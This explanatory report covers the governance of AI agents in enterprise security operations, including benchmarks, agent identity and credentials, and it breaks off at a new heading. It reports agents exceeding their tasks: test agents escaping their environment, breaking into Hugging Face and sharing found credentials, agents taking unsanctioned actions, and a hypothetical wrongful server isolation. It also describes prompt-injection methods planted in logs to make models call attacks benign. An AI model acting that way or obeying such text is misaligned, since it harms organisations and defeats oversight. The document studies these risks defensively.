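# Governing autonomous AI agents in enterprise security operations: identity, observability and decision tracking

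## Security operations and the move from fixed playbooks to agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. SOCs have long automated parts of this work with playbooks, which are response procedures that engineers write in advance and that run in a fixed order. Software companies now also sell AI agents for this work. An agent is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. It can read an alert, search for evidence and, where the SOC permits, cut a computer off the network or disable an account without a person approving each step. To govern such an agent, an organisation has to give it an identity, limit what it may do, record what it did and why, and name the people who supervise and answer for it.

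### From alert to containment

Every SOC does the same core work, according to Hubbard, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates those that matter and responds to real threats. Suppose a program on an application server, a machine that runs business software for many users, renames thousands of files within a few minutes.

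Detection begins on each laptop or server, where endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records running programs, file changes and network connections, and raises an alert when they match a suspicious pattern. One such pattern is the mass renaming of files, because ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key, often renames each file as it goes. The alert is then sent to the security information and event management (SIEM) platform, the central store for logs and alerts from across the organisation. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, such platforms bring together data that would otherwise be scattered. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) asked SOC staff what triggers a response from their team, and 86% named endpoint alerts, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77%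 named reports from ordinary users.

The next step is triage, the quick decision whether an alert deserves more work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that the vast majority of alerts do not correspond to a threat that anyone needs to act on. An analyst looks at what the server does, which account started the renaming and whether the same alert has fired before. If the case still looks bad, the analyst investigates how the program reached the server, whether the account logged in from somewhere unusual and whether other machines show the same behaviour. Some of the answers are in the SIEM, while others are in a change calendar or known to the person who runs the server.

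If the evidence points to ransomware, the SOC moves to containment, meaning any action that limits an attack. The analyst can use the EDR to isolate the server, which blocks its network traffic, and can disable the account behind the renaming. Cleaning up and restoring the files come later.

This work takes time, and the backlog is the main argument for automating more of it. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which an alert waited 55 minutes on average before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation then took about 75 minutes. He compares these figures with an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from the first compromised computer to others, a step known as "breakout". Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs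 and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. Estimates of the load also differ widely. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, gives a figure of more than 3,000 alerts a day, while Kohgadai's median organisation receives about 100 and a few very large ones pull the mean close to 1,000. According to Fuchs, many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts unexamined; in Kohgadai's survey the average is 28%.

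### A path written in advance and a path chosen at run time

The established way to handle the backlog is a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs playbooks. A playbook for suspected ransomware might look up the server's owner, isolate the server if the alert's severity passes a threshold, disable the account, open a ticket and page the engineer on duty. An engineer wrote every branch of the playbook, so anyone who opens it can work out the worst thing it could do, and a colleague can review a change before it goes live.

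A playbook's fixed steps also limit what it can handle, because it uses only the information its writer thought to have it look up. *AgentSOC* (2026), which presents a proof of concept for an agent-based alternative, criticizes rule-based systems as rigid and static playbooks for taking little account of context.

An agent works in a loop. The SOC gives a language model the alert, instructions and a list of tools, such as a SIEM search, a staff directory lookup or the EDR's isolation command. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again until it reaches a verdict or a step limit. In the test environment in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, for example, each agent starts from a single alert and searches a live SIEM for evidence before deciding whether to escalate. *AgentSOC* extends the loop towards response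 with a system that proposes how an attack might continue, then ranks possible containment actions by company policy and business impact.

An engineer can read an agent's instructions and list its tools before it runs, but cannot see which path it will take, and a second run on the same alert may take a different one. Instructions also control an agent only loosely. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Adding the same policy text to both models' instructions shifted the two models in opposite directions. A playbook engine does not vary in this way, because a rule is either in its code or missing.

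The two kinds of automation overlap in practice, since an agent can also choose among ready-made playbooks. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing autonomous cyber defence, considers agents that recommend, sequence or execute playbooks. A reviewer can still read each playbook in advance, but the evidence is interpreted and the playbook chosen at run time.

### Advising, reversible action and high-impact action

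Two agents with the same model and tools can hold very different authority. An advisory agent only proposes actions, and a person decides whether to take them. A SOC may let another agent carry out reversible actions alone, meaning actions that the team can undo within a set time. Kang and colleagues give the example of quarantining one computer, since a SOC can lift the quarantine within minutes. High-impact actions carry heavy business or legal consequences. Kang and colleagues' examples include freezing the account under which a critical service runs and revoking credentials across a whole company.

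Official advice sets a similar limit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published in 2026, recommends that agents act alone only where the action is narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and that a person approve any action that has a high impact or changes the state of a system. Read literally, these recommendations conflict on the most familiar containment action, isolating a computer, which is reversible but also changes the state of a system. Presumably the directorate intends preapproval to resolve the conflict, though each SOC must still decide which computers to preapprove for isolation.

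Analysts disagree about whether wrong automated actions or late responses are the greater danger. In the interviews reported in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one analyst called automated response actions too risky and doubted that they were feasible. Another thought that acting late was worse than acting on a wrong classification: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". An administrator can unlock it the next day. This argument is reasonable for one employee's account but much weaker for an account that a customer service depends on.

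### How far SOCs have gone by 2026

Most SOCs now use AI of some kind. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, which the SANS Institute published in June 2026 with sponsors' support, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, and the other 43% used them outside one. The question covered all machine learning, including kinds much older than language models, so the results are better evidence of loose organisation than of agent use.

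Estimates of agent adoption vary too widely to describe the same thing. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, 67% of respondents said their organisation's security tools include agentic AI. Dropzone AI, which sells SOC agents, cites a far lower estimate from the analyst firm Gartner, which puts stand-alone SOC agents at 1% to 5% of their market and rates their maturity as "embryonic". Definitions probably explain most of the gap, since Darktrace asked about agentic AI anywhere among an organisation's security tools, while Gartner's estimate covers stand-alone SOC agents. Darktrace also acknowledges that some respondents may be confusing one type of AI with another.

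What SOCs let AI do is a better guide than what they say they own. Only 14% of Darktrace's respondents let AI take some remediation actions independently, while 70% let it act with human approval and 13% let it only recommend. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents ran AI in their SOC. Of those, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically and a further 13% extended this to medium-risk ones, which together make up about 17% of everyone surveyed. Nobody reported full autonomy without supervision. Both companies have an interest in making autonomy look normal, so their low numbers are easier to believe. However, both surveys recorded what respondents said they allow, and neither counted how often an agent had isolated anything.

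An article in The Hacker News (2026) by Conifers, another vendor, reports on a survey of roughly 200 SOCs for the SOC-CMM maturity report. Use of AI agents had risen 118% in a year, but the article omits the starting level, so the figure does not show how widely agents are used. About 10% of the SOCs said that AI had brought them excellent value and 19% good value, while 71% reported some value or none. Conifers blames tools that do not share context with one another, the problem its own product is meant to solve, but the survey figures do not test that explanation.

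Studies that do not come from vendors show more modest uses. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers embedded in a working SOC built an AI companion and watched analysts use it on real tickets. The analysts were suspicious of its reports until they could check screenshots of the lookups behind them. Some wariness was to be expected because management had not officially sanctioned the tool, and it might fade once an employer approves such a system. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described language models used in production to write incident reports and train new staff. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reviews earlier empirical work and finds that practitioners consistently view AI as "augmentative rather than autonomous". A few studies of assistants cannot rule out more autonomous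 use in other SOCs, but they are consistent with Kang and colleagues' statement that fully unattended cyber defence is "not yet ordinary practice".

Automatic containment is already on the market and does not need an agent. Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Security Operations*, a report on a Microsoft event, describes a feature named Attack Disruption, in which machine-learning models detect an attack in progress and disable an identity or a device within seconds. Microsoft's staff were more cautious about letting an agent take an action such as quarantining a device, and advised customers to begin with reading, triage and analysis and then "graduate to act". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice in July, after agents in an OpenAI test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It still expected agents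 to become a powerful help to defenders, but told organisations to start with lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

### A migration that looked like ransomware

The following hypothetical case shows what can go wrong once an agent has permission to act. It is slightly adapted from one that Kang and colleagues devised to try out their framework.

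During a data migration that a company has approved, a program renames files in bulk on a critical application server. An agent in the company's SOC receives an alert and mistakes the activity for ransomware. It isolates the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the service account that the application uses to run and to reach other systems. These actions take down a service that customers use. The limits set for the agent did not account for the migration window.

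A fixed playbook could have made the same mistake. Security tools have interrupted services without any agent being at fault. Kang and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example, though they note that it was not a case of mistaken containment. When a playbook makes an error, an engineer can open it, find the step that isolated the server and see which check was missing. Tracing an agent's error this way is possible only if a system recorded the agent's steps during the run.

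The case also shows that an action can be both reversible and high-impact. Kang and colleagues class this agent as one that takes reversible actions, and as they describe it, the rollback succeeds. Elsewhere, however, their example of a high-impact action is freezing the account of a critical service. The SOC can reconnect the server and unfreeze the account, but it cannot undo the outage that customers have already experienced.

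Once the service is running again, the company has to establish which agent acted, which is harder if several work in the SOC and some share an account. It also has to establish whether the agent froze the service account on its own authority, that of the analyst on duty, or that of whoever installed the agent. Finally, it needs to know what evidence led the agent to treat the renaming as an attack, whether the agent looked for an approved change, and who could have stopped it before the server went offline.

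## How accurate security agents are, and how attackers can mislead them

The agent in the migration case misread an ordinary event and took down a service. Whether a SOC can accept that risk depends on how often its agent is wrong and how easily an attacker can mislead it. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Some test whether a model can answer questions about an attack, and others, including several from 2026, test what an agent does with an alert or a compromised computer.

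### Answering questions about an attack

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents investigate an attack by searching logs. The team, which included Microsoft security researchers, simulated eight attacks on the cloud systems of a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. An agent receives an alert and is asked for a detail of the attack, such as the identifier of an account involved. It has up to 25 turns to search the tables and answer. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that matches a step on the way to the correct one earns 0.4 points if that step comes just before the answer, and less if it comes earlier.

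The 2026 conference version of the paper gives scores for 19 models on 589 questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The much older GPT-4o scored 0.293. Because the averages include partial credit, even Claude Opus 4.5 fully answered at most 61% of the questions. Scores have risen quickly from one generation of models to the next, so newer models would probably do better.

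Microsoft (2025) wrote in October that new models were close to the 56.3% achieved with special techniques but had not passed it. The two best models have since passed it. The techniques would be hard to use in a SOC because they gave the agent up to three attempts and used the benchmark score, which a live investigation doesn't have, to decide when it should try again.

The logs an agent can search also make a large difference to how well it performs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with only raw logs, and 0.459 with only alerts. Part of this effect arises because the researchers built the questions from the alert tables. Still, the results suggest that an agent that investigates alerts well may do worse on attacks that triggered no alerts.

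*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) is a multiple-choice benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike. It has 609 questions about malware, based on records of what each program did when the researchers ran it on an isolated computer, and 588 questions about 45 threat intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. A model had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly and 43–53% of the threat intelligence questions, while random guessing would score about 0.6% and 1.7%. The malware scores were corrected after a Microsoft team found a bug in the original code. Reasoning at length before answering improved scores less than it does in mathematics and coding. All the models tested predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

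Deason and colleagues warn against using their scores to predict accuracy in production. They also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not show whether a system can decide when to act, which is the main difficulty in live containment. A system answering a question about an attack can take for granted that one happened, but most alerts have a harmless cause. In a live incident, unlike in a benchmark with fixed logs, the intruder keeps moving while the agent reads. Isolating the wrong server can cause an outage rather than just a lost point, and the right action can depend on business facts, such as a migration window. Deason and colleagues hope to add a test of incident response, but expect the correct answers to be hard to define because priorities vary between organisations.

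### Deciding whether an alert matters

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests agents on a task closer to a SOC's daily work, searching a SIEM before deciding whether to escalate an alert. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity and tested the agents on 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which were part of an attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest agent made at most three searches and decided in one pass. It did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

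The transcripts show that when none of an agent's searches returned a record, the agent usually treated this as a sign that nothing had happened. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts in that situation. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Having an agent review its own verdict reduced accuracy. One approach corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132.

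The researchers then designed a system with separate roles. One agent plans the searches and reaches a verdict. A second agent challenges that verdict without having seen the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them and can ask for more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has done a sufficiently complete search. With the same GPT-4.1 model, it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A SOC buying an agent therefore learns little from knowing which model it uses.

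The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers designed the new system after studying errors on the same alerts they used to test it. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to distinguish from harmless ones, because 220 of the 225 came from two web-server detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in this sample. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attacks without a false alarm, although no SOC could have known this in advance. The paper's figures imply that the redesigned agent caught 218, with 12 false alarms. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the agent detects attacks that resemble normal work.

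### Rare attacks and false alarms

In that sample, 18% of the alerts belonged to an attack. The share in a live queue is usually far lower, which makes a positive verdict much less reliable. Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 1% are real attacks. Its agent catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts. These numbers are invented, but they give the following result:

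| | Agent flags the alert | Agent dismisses the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless activity | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged alerts, or about 32%, are real attacks. This share is called the agent's precision. It follows from the share of alerts that are attacks (*p*), the share of attacks the agent catches (*r*) and the share of harmless alerts it wrongly flags (*f*).

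precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Even if the agent caught all 100 attacks, its precision would rise only to 34%. To reach 90%, it would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of harmless alerts to about 0.1%. The agent's 98% overall accuracy obscures this problem, because an agent that dismissed every alert would be right on 99% of them.

Whether 32% is good enough depends on what the agent does after a positive verdict. If it only escalates, analysts have 293 alerts to read instead of 10,000, and about a third of them are real attacks. If it isolates a computer every time, 198 of those isolations are unnecessary. A SOC has to weigh that disruption when it sets the threshold for letting an agent act alone. Missed attacks are also hard to find afterwards, because an analyst who rechecked dismissed alerts at random would read about 1,900 of them for each attack found.

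The redesigned agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the harmless alerts, and 95% of its positive verdicts were correct. If its error rates stayed the same in a queue where only 1% of alerts were attacks, only about 45% of its positive verdicts would be correct.

### From finding the intruder to containing the attack

Agents are better at finding signs of an attack than at planning what to do about it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on disk copies from ten compromised computers, along with alerts and security scans. Each model had to reconstruct the intrusion and write a plan to repair the damage. Three language models graded the work against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

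The best model in the test, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, averaged over detection and planning. No model found every problem and planned every fix for any of the ten computers. Every model did worse at planning than at detection, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was about 35 points. Typically an agent's plan included the obvious first fix and omitted the rest. Average detection was 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder return after a cleanup, compared with 75.4% for direct traces of the intrusion. A SOC that let such an agent close an incident could leave the intruder a way back in. However, the test had no live attacker and the models only wrote plans, so the results don't show what happens when an agent acts.

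*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated this last step in 40 incidents. In each, an attacker moves from a phishing email to stolen passwords, to other computers and finally to the company's data. The defending agent has 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate computers, block internet domains or reset user accounts. Barnes scored the agent's actions and ignored the claims in its report. An incident counted as a false positive if the agent took at least one wrong containment action.

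| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with a wrong action | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against unrelated targets. GPT-5.2 looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. The best model, DeepSeek 3.2, did so before 54.2%.

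Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it investigated for longer and made fewer wrong moves. But much of its advantage comes from acting less often. It took a wrong action in 72% of the incidents where it acted, about the same as DeepSeek 3.2 at 70%. Every incident involved a real attack, so the 37.5% in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action were missed opportunities, which the scoring did not penalise.

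The simulation may exaggerate how readily agents act, because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples and the short deadline may have encouraged haste. Forty incidents per model is also a small sample. On the other hand, the agents never faced an alert with a harmless cause, the kind they would see most often in a SOC.

### Trials with analysts and evidence from live SOCs

Evidence from working analysts is more favourable, but it concerns people who use an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using an agent from Dropzone AI completed simulated investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy than analysts without it. Researchers randomly assigned the 148 participants to the two groups, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The comparison group worked manually in the security products AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel,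 according to Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study*.

Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance, supported the trial of its own product, although it is unclear how much of the cost it paid. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data and that the alliance says the company did not influence the findings. However, the alliance's press release presented the report as joint work with Dropzone AI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

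Random assignment makes the gain in speed fairly believable for the tasks tested. But the trial had only two scenarios, and both began after the hardest filtering was done. The trial covered escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to the report as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It did not measure how the agent handles a queue of mostly harmless alerts, or how it performs when no analyst checks its work. It also cannot show whether analysts would rely on the agent too much after months of use.

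*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey published in May, finds little evidence from live SOCs and few tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. Only one of its core studies tested whether a system that works in one environment also works in another. This gap matters to buyers because normal activity differs so much between companies.

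Some published results rest on very little data. A prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) judged all six synthetic alerts in its test correctly, while a simple rule-based system caught 75% of the attacks, a difference of one alert. In a wider review, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) find fairly strong evidence for network and IT agents that read data and diagnose problems, but much less complete evidence for agents that change a system. The pattern in security research is similar.

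### When attackers write what the agent reads

The error rates so far mostly describe mistakes that no attacker caused. An attacker can also cause mistakes through prompt injection, placing text in data that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the data it analyses as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls the attack indirect when the text arrives in outside material such as a web page or a database. It cites the 2025 EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, in which an email with planted instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

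A SOC agent is especially exposed to instructions planted by attackers because its job is to read material that comes from them. Attackers write the phishing emails it investigates, name the malicious files and choose the usernames they try to log in with. They also choose the web addresses they request from a company's server, which logs them automatically, so a request that carries an attack can also include an instruction telling the agent to ignore it. An attacker needs no password or inside access to put text in front of the agent.

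Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. They planted text in synthetic logs of attacks and had the model classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Without defences, the planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average. That average understates the danger because it includes kinds of text that almost never worked, whereas a real attacker would use whatever works best. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions had no effect on classification, but text that falsely claimed authority made the model label 68% of the malicious logs as benign. In summaries, text that imitated the log's structure succeeded 96% of the time.

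The summaries are also harder to monitor. In most of these cases the model left the attack out, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act, without calling the log benign. A filter that looked only for suspicious "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of them.

Pandey and Bhujang tested three defences. Marking each log field as untrusted data reduced the average attack success rate to 17.3%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%, and replacing that filter with a fixed set of permitted outputs reduced it to 11.8%. However, when attackers used false claims of authority to mislead classification, 33% of attacks succeeded against this last defence, compared with 15% against marking alone. Restricting the outputs cannot stop planted text from influencing which one the model chooses.

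Newer models with real tools are also vulnerable. Barnes planted text in all his simulated incidents and counted an attack as successful if the agent used a detail from that text in an action, such as a domain name that appeared nowhere else. Obvious attempts worked in 0–7% of cases, while text that fitted the incident worked in 15–25%, depending on the model. Attackers could use this to turn the SOC's tools against the company. In the migration case, for example, an intruder who could not encrypt the server might still get the agent to isolate it, which would take down the same service.

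Neither test let the attacker watch a defence and adjust to it. Chhabra and colleagues cite research on agents outside the SOC in which attackers who did adapt succeeded half the time against eight defences. A SOC should therefore expect some planted text to get through any filter it buys. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping the origin of each piece of text visible and requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. For severe alerts, they would treat the model's output only as advice. These measures seem sensible, but the experiment did not test them. If software outside the model limits what the agent may do, those limits would still hold after an attacker had fooled the model.

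### Going beyond the task

An agent overreaches when it exceeds its task without any attacker's help. For example, a SOC might ask an agent only to investigate an alert, and the agent might reset an employee's password to get more evidence. This is overreach even if the agent's diagnosis is right, so a more accurate agent would not necessarily overreach less. By contrast, an agent that is allowed to isolate servers and isolates the wrong one has made an ordinary error.

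Most of the wrong containment actions in Barnes's simulation also seem to have happened without help from planted text. For each model, the success rates for every kind of planted text add up to well below its rate of wrong actions. But these agents had permission to use the containment tools, so their results show poor judgement about when to act and do not measure overreach. Chhabra and colleagues describe two ways an agent can go wrong without an attacker. A badly worded request may override its standing instructions, and a long history of earlier messages may gradually change what it does. Both seem plausible in a SOC, where an urgent request can be vague and an investigation can run for hours.

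The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, in which they had internet access and safety classifiers were turned off. A SOC cannot use this as an estimate for its own agent, which would have different tasks, tools and safeguards. But the result, like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI test agents, shows that defining an agent's task does not guarantee that the agent will stay within it.

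Research offers little help in estimating the risk more precisely. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of agents. About two thirds dealt with hostile input, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% with weaknesses in how agents act, including misuse of tools and escape from a restricted environment. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

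## Agent identity: registration, credentials, ownership and retirement

Software outside the model can limit an agent only if it can identify which agent is making a request. If all of a SOC's agents share one account, the EDR cannot set different limits for an agent that only reads logs and one that isolates servers. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, which is a unique identifier that other systems can verify, tied to the agent's credentials and to a responsible owner. A credential, such as a key or a certificate, is what the agent presents to prove that the identifier belongs to it.

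### Borrowed accounts and forgotten keys

Many early agents have no such identity, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The post draws on public comments and conversations with companies but doesn't count cases, so it is better evidence of what worries specialists than of how common each fault is.

One fault is credential sharing, where people give an agent their own password or let several agents use one account. If the agent in the migration case shared an account with the analyst on duty, the EDR's log would show that the account isolated the server, but not whether the analyst or the agent did it. Sharing credentials therefore removes non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

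Long-lived secrets are another fault. The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is often an API key, a fixed string that a program sends to get access. Developers leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where they may keep working for years and where agents as well as thieves can find them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* notes that the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face found working credentials there and shared access details with one another. Those agents were part of a laboratory's evaluation, but a SOC agent searches logs all day and could find a key in the same way.

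The post also criticises running agents under users' own accounts, usually on their own computers. The agent then has all the user's permissions, and other systems record its actions as the user's. This is especially risky in a SOC, because an analyst's account may be able to isolate computers and read sensitive logs. Local agents are also hard to include in a central list. NIST's other two warnings are about overly broad permissions and approval requests so frequent that people stop reading them.

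A borrowed account is also impractical for most SOC agents, because an agent that starts when an alert arrives at 3 a.m. has no signed-in user to borrow from. In its customer guidance, AWS distinguishes agents that work for a user from agents started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. AWS recommends separating agent permissions from human ones.

### Discovery, registration and an owner

An organisation can register only the agents it knows about. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had unknown agents. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells identity security for AI agents and so benefits from a high figure. The figure also does not show how many unknown agents each organisation had or how much harm they could do. An organisation with an unapproved meeting assistant would count the same as one with an unapproved agent that had access to the EDR. Still,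 a much lower figure would also be a reason to search for unknown agents before writing rules.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from companies such as IBM, Google and Amazon, recommends adopting agents in phases in its guidance *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). In the first phase, organisations find and register all their agents, close shared accounts and start keeping logs that nobody can alter. Short-lived credentials and finer access rules come later.

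A search cannot find agents deployed after it ends. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* by Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, the US National Security Agency advises developers to keep a trusted registry and deny access to any identity or key outside it. Under this stricter rule, an unregistered agent could not connect to the SIEM with its own credentials. An agent using an analyst's password could still connect, however, because the SIEM would identify it as the analyst. A SOC therefore has to stop credential sharing before the registry can keep unknown agents out.

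The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that a registry store each agent's identifiers and versions, the running identities that may use them, its stage of life, its owner's contact details and its risk class. It treats the code, model version, tools and configuration as facts that an agent's identity can carry. A SOC needs these facts in the registry too, because it cannot notice a change without a record of the approved state. An entry for the agent in the migration case might look like this:

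| Field | Example | What the SOC uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Containment agent, version 7 | Linking each log entry to one approved configuration |
| Purpose and risk class | Investigates endpoint alerts and isolates computers; high risk | Choosing how strict the controls should be |
| Owner and contact | A named engineer and a named deputy | Finding someone who can explain, change or retire the agent |
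| Permitted running identities | This program, on two named SOC servers | Rejecting a copy that runs anywhere else |
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version | Noticing a change of model |
| Instructions and tools | Version 12 of the instructions; SIEM search, staff directory, EDR isolation | Noticing a new tool or an edited instruction |
| Permissions | A link to the rules in force | Comparing what the agent may do with what it needs |
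| State and dates | Active; next review in six months | Finding agents that nobody uses any more |

Such an agent very likely falls under the coalition's strictest controls, which include short-lived identities, continuous checks and human approval of critical actions. These controls apply to highly capable agents with administrative access. Agents count as highly capable from level 3 upwards on the coalition's 0-to-5 autonomy scale, and an "incident remediation agent" is the example for level 4.

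The owner should be a person rather than a mailing list, because someone may need to make a decision about the agent at any hour. The owner need not be the person who started a particular run, and if an alert started the run, there may be no such person. Because people change jobs, a SOC can name a deputy and refuse to renew the agent's credentials if both posts fall vacant.

### How SPIFFE issues an identity

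Once the agent is in the registry, it needs a credential that proves which entry it belongs to. One established way to issue such credentials is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for giving identities to running programs, which it calls workloads. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) argues that an agent is a workload like any other and can use the same method. The paper is a draft proposal that engineers from AWS, OpenAI and three other companies submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no official standing, and this version expired on 1 October 2026.

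For the containment agent, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The company sets up a trust domain, a group of systems that accept the same issuer of identities. It gives the agent an identifier made up of the domain's name and a path, such as `soc/containment-agent`.
2. When the agent's program starts, software on the platform collects facts about it, such as which machine or cloud environment it is running in. This check is called attestation.
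3. The issuer compares these facts with what it expects of the containment agent. If they match, it links the running program to the identifier.
4. The issuer gives the program a short-lived identity document, called an SVID. In one common form, this is a certificate that contains the identifier, a public key and an expiry time. The program holds the matching private key and keeps it secret.
5. The agent connects to a tool. Both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys, a procedure called mutual TLS. The tool checks who issued the agent's certificate and whether it has expired, and then looks up what the identifier may do.
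6. Before the document expires, the platform replaces it, along with the key.

Two complications are likely in a SOC. A commercial EDR may not accept these documents, in which case the agent has to exchange its SVID for a credential the product accepts. Companies also often place a proxy between programs and tools. If the proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one, the tool receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues suggest having the agent sign each request as well, so that proof of its identity still reaches the tool.

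A valid SVID is good evidence that the issuer checked a program with the expected properties and that the caller holds that program's private key. In the migration case, the EDR's log would name the containment agent, so nobody would need to ask whether the analyst had isolated the server. A copy of the program on an unapproved machine could not get an SVID if the issuer's check covers the machine.

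The document doesn't have to identify the model version, the instructions or the task. Kasselman and colleagues describe the agent as the program that sends text to a language model and acts on the reply, with the model as a separate component. If an outside provider runs the model, the platform's check doesn't cover it, so the provider could replace the model without changing the agent's identity. The identity would also stay the same if an engineer edited instructions that the program loads from a database. Prompt injection doesn't affect the check either, because a manipulated agent still runs on the right machine and holds the right key.

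The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a signed manifest, a file that lists an agent's approved code or model and its version. Separate software compares the manifest with what the agent has actually loaded. If they differ, the software blocks the agent from high-impact actions and starts to revoke its identity. This guards against an attack in which someone swaps the model while the agent keeps its credentials. For high-risk agents, the coalition recommends running the code in a protected area of the processor. The protected area creates the private key itself and signs a measurement of the software inside.

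These checks work best when a company runs the model on its own computers. A company using a hosted model would presumably have to rely on the provider's statement about which version answered. Even a perfect manifest would only show that the approved model was running. The models in Barnes's simulation would have passed such a check while isolating the wrong computers.

### What a thief can do with each credential

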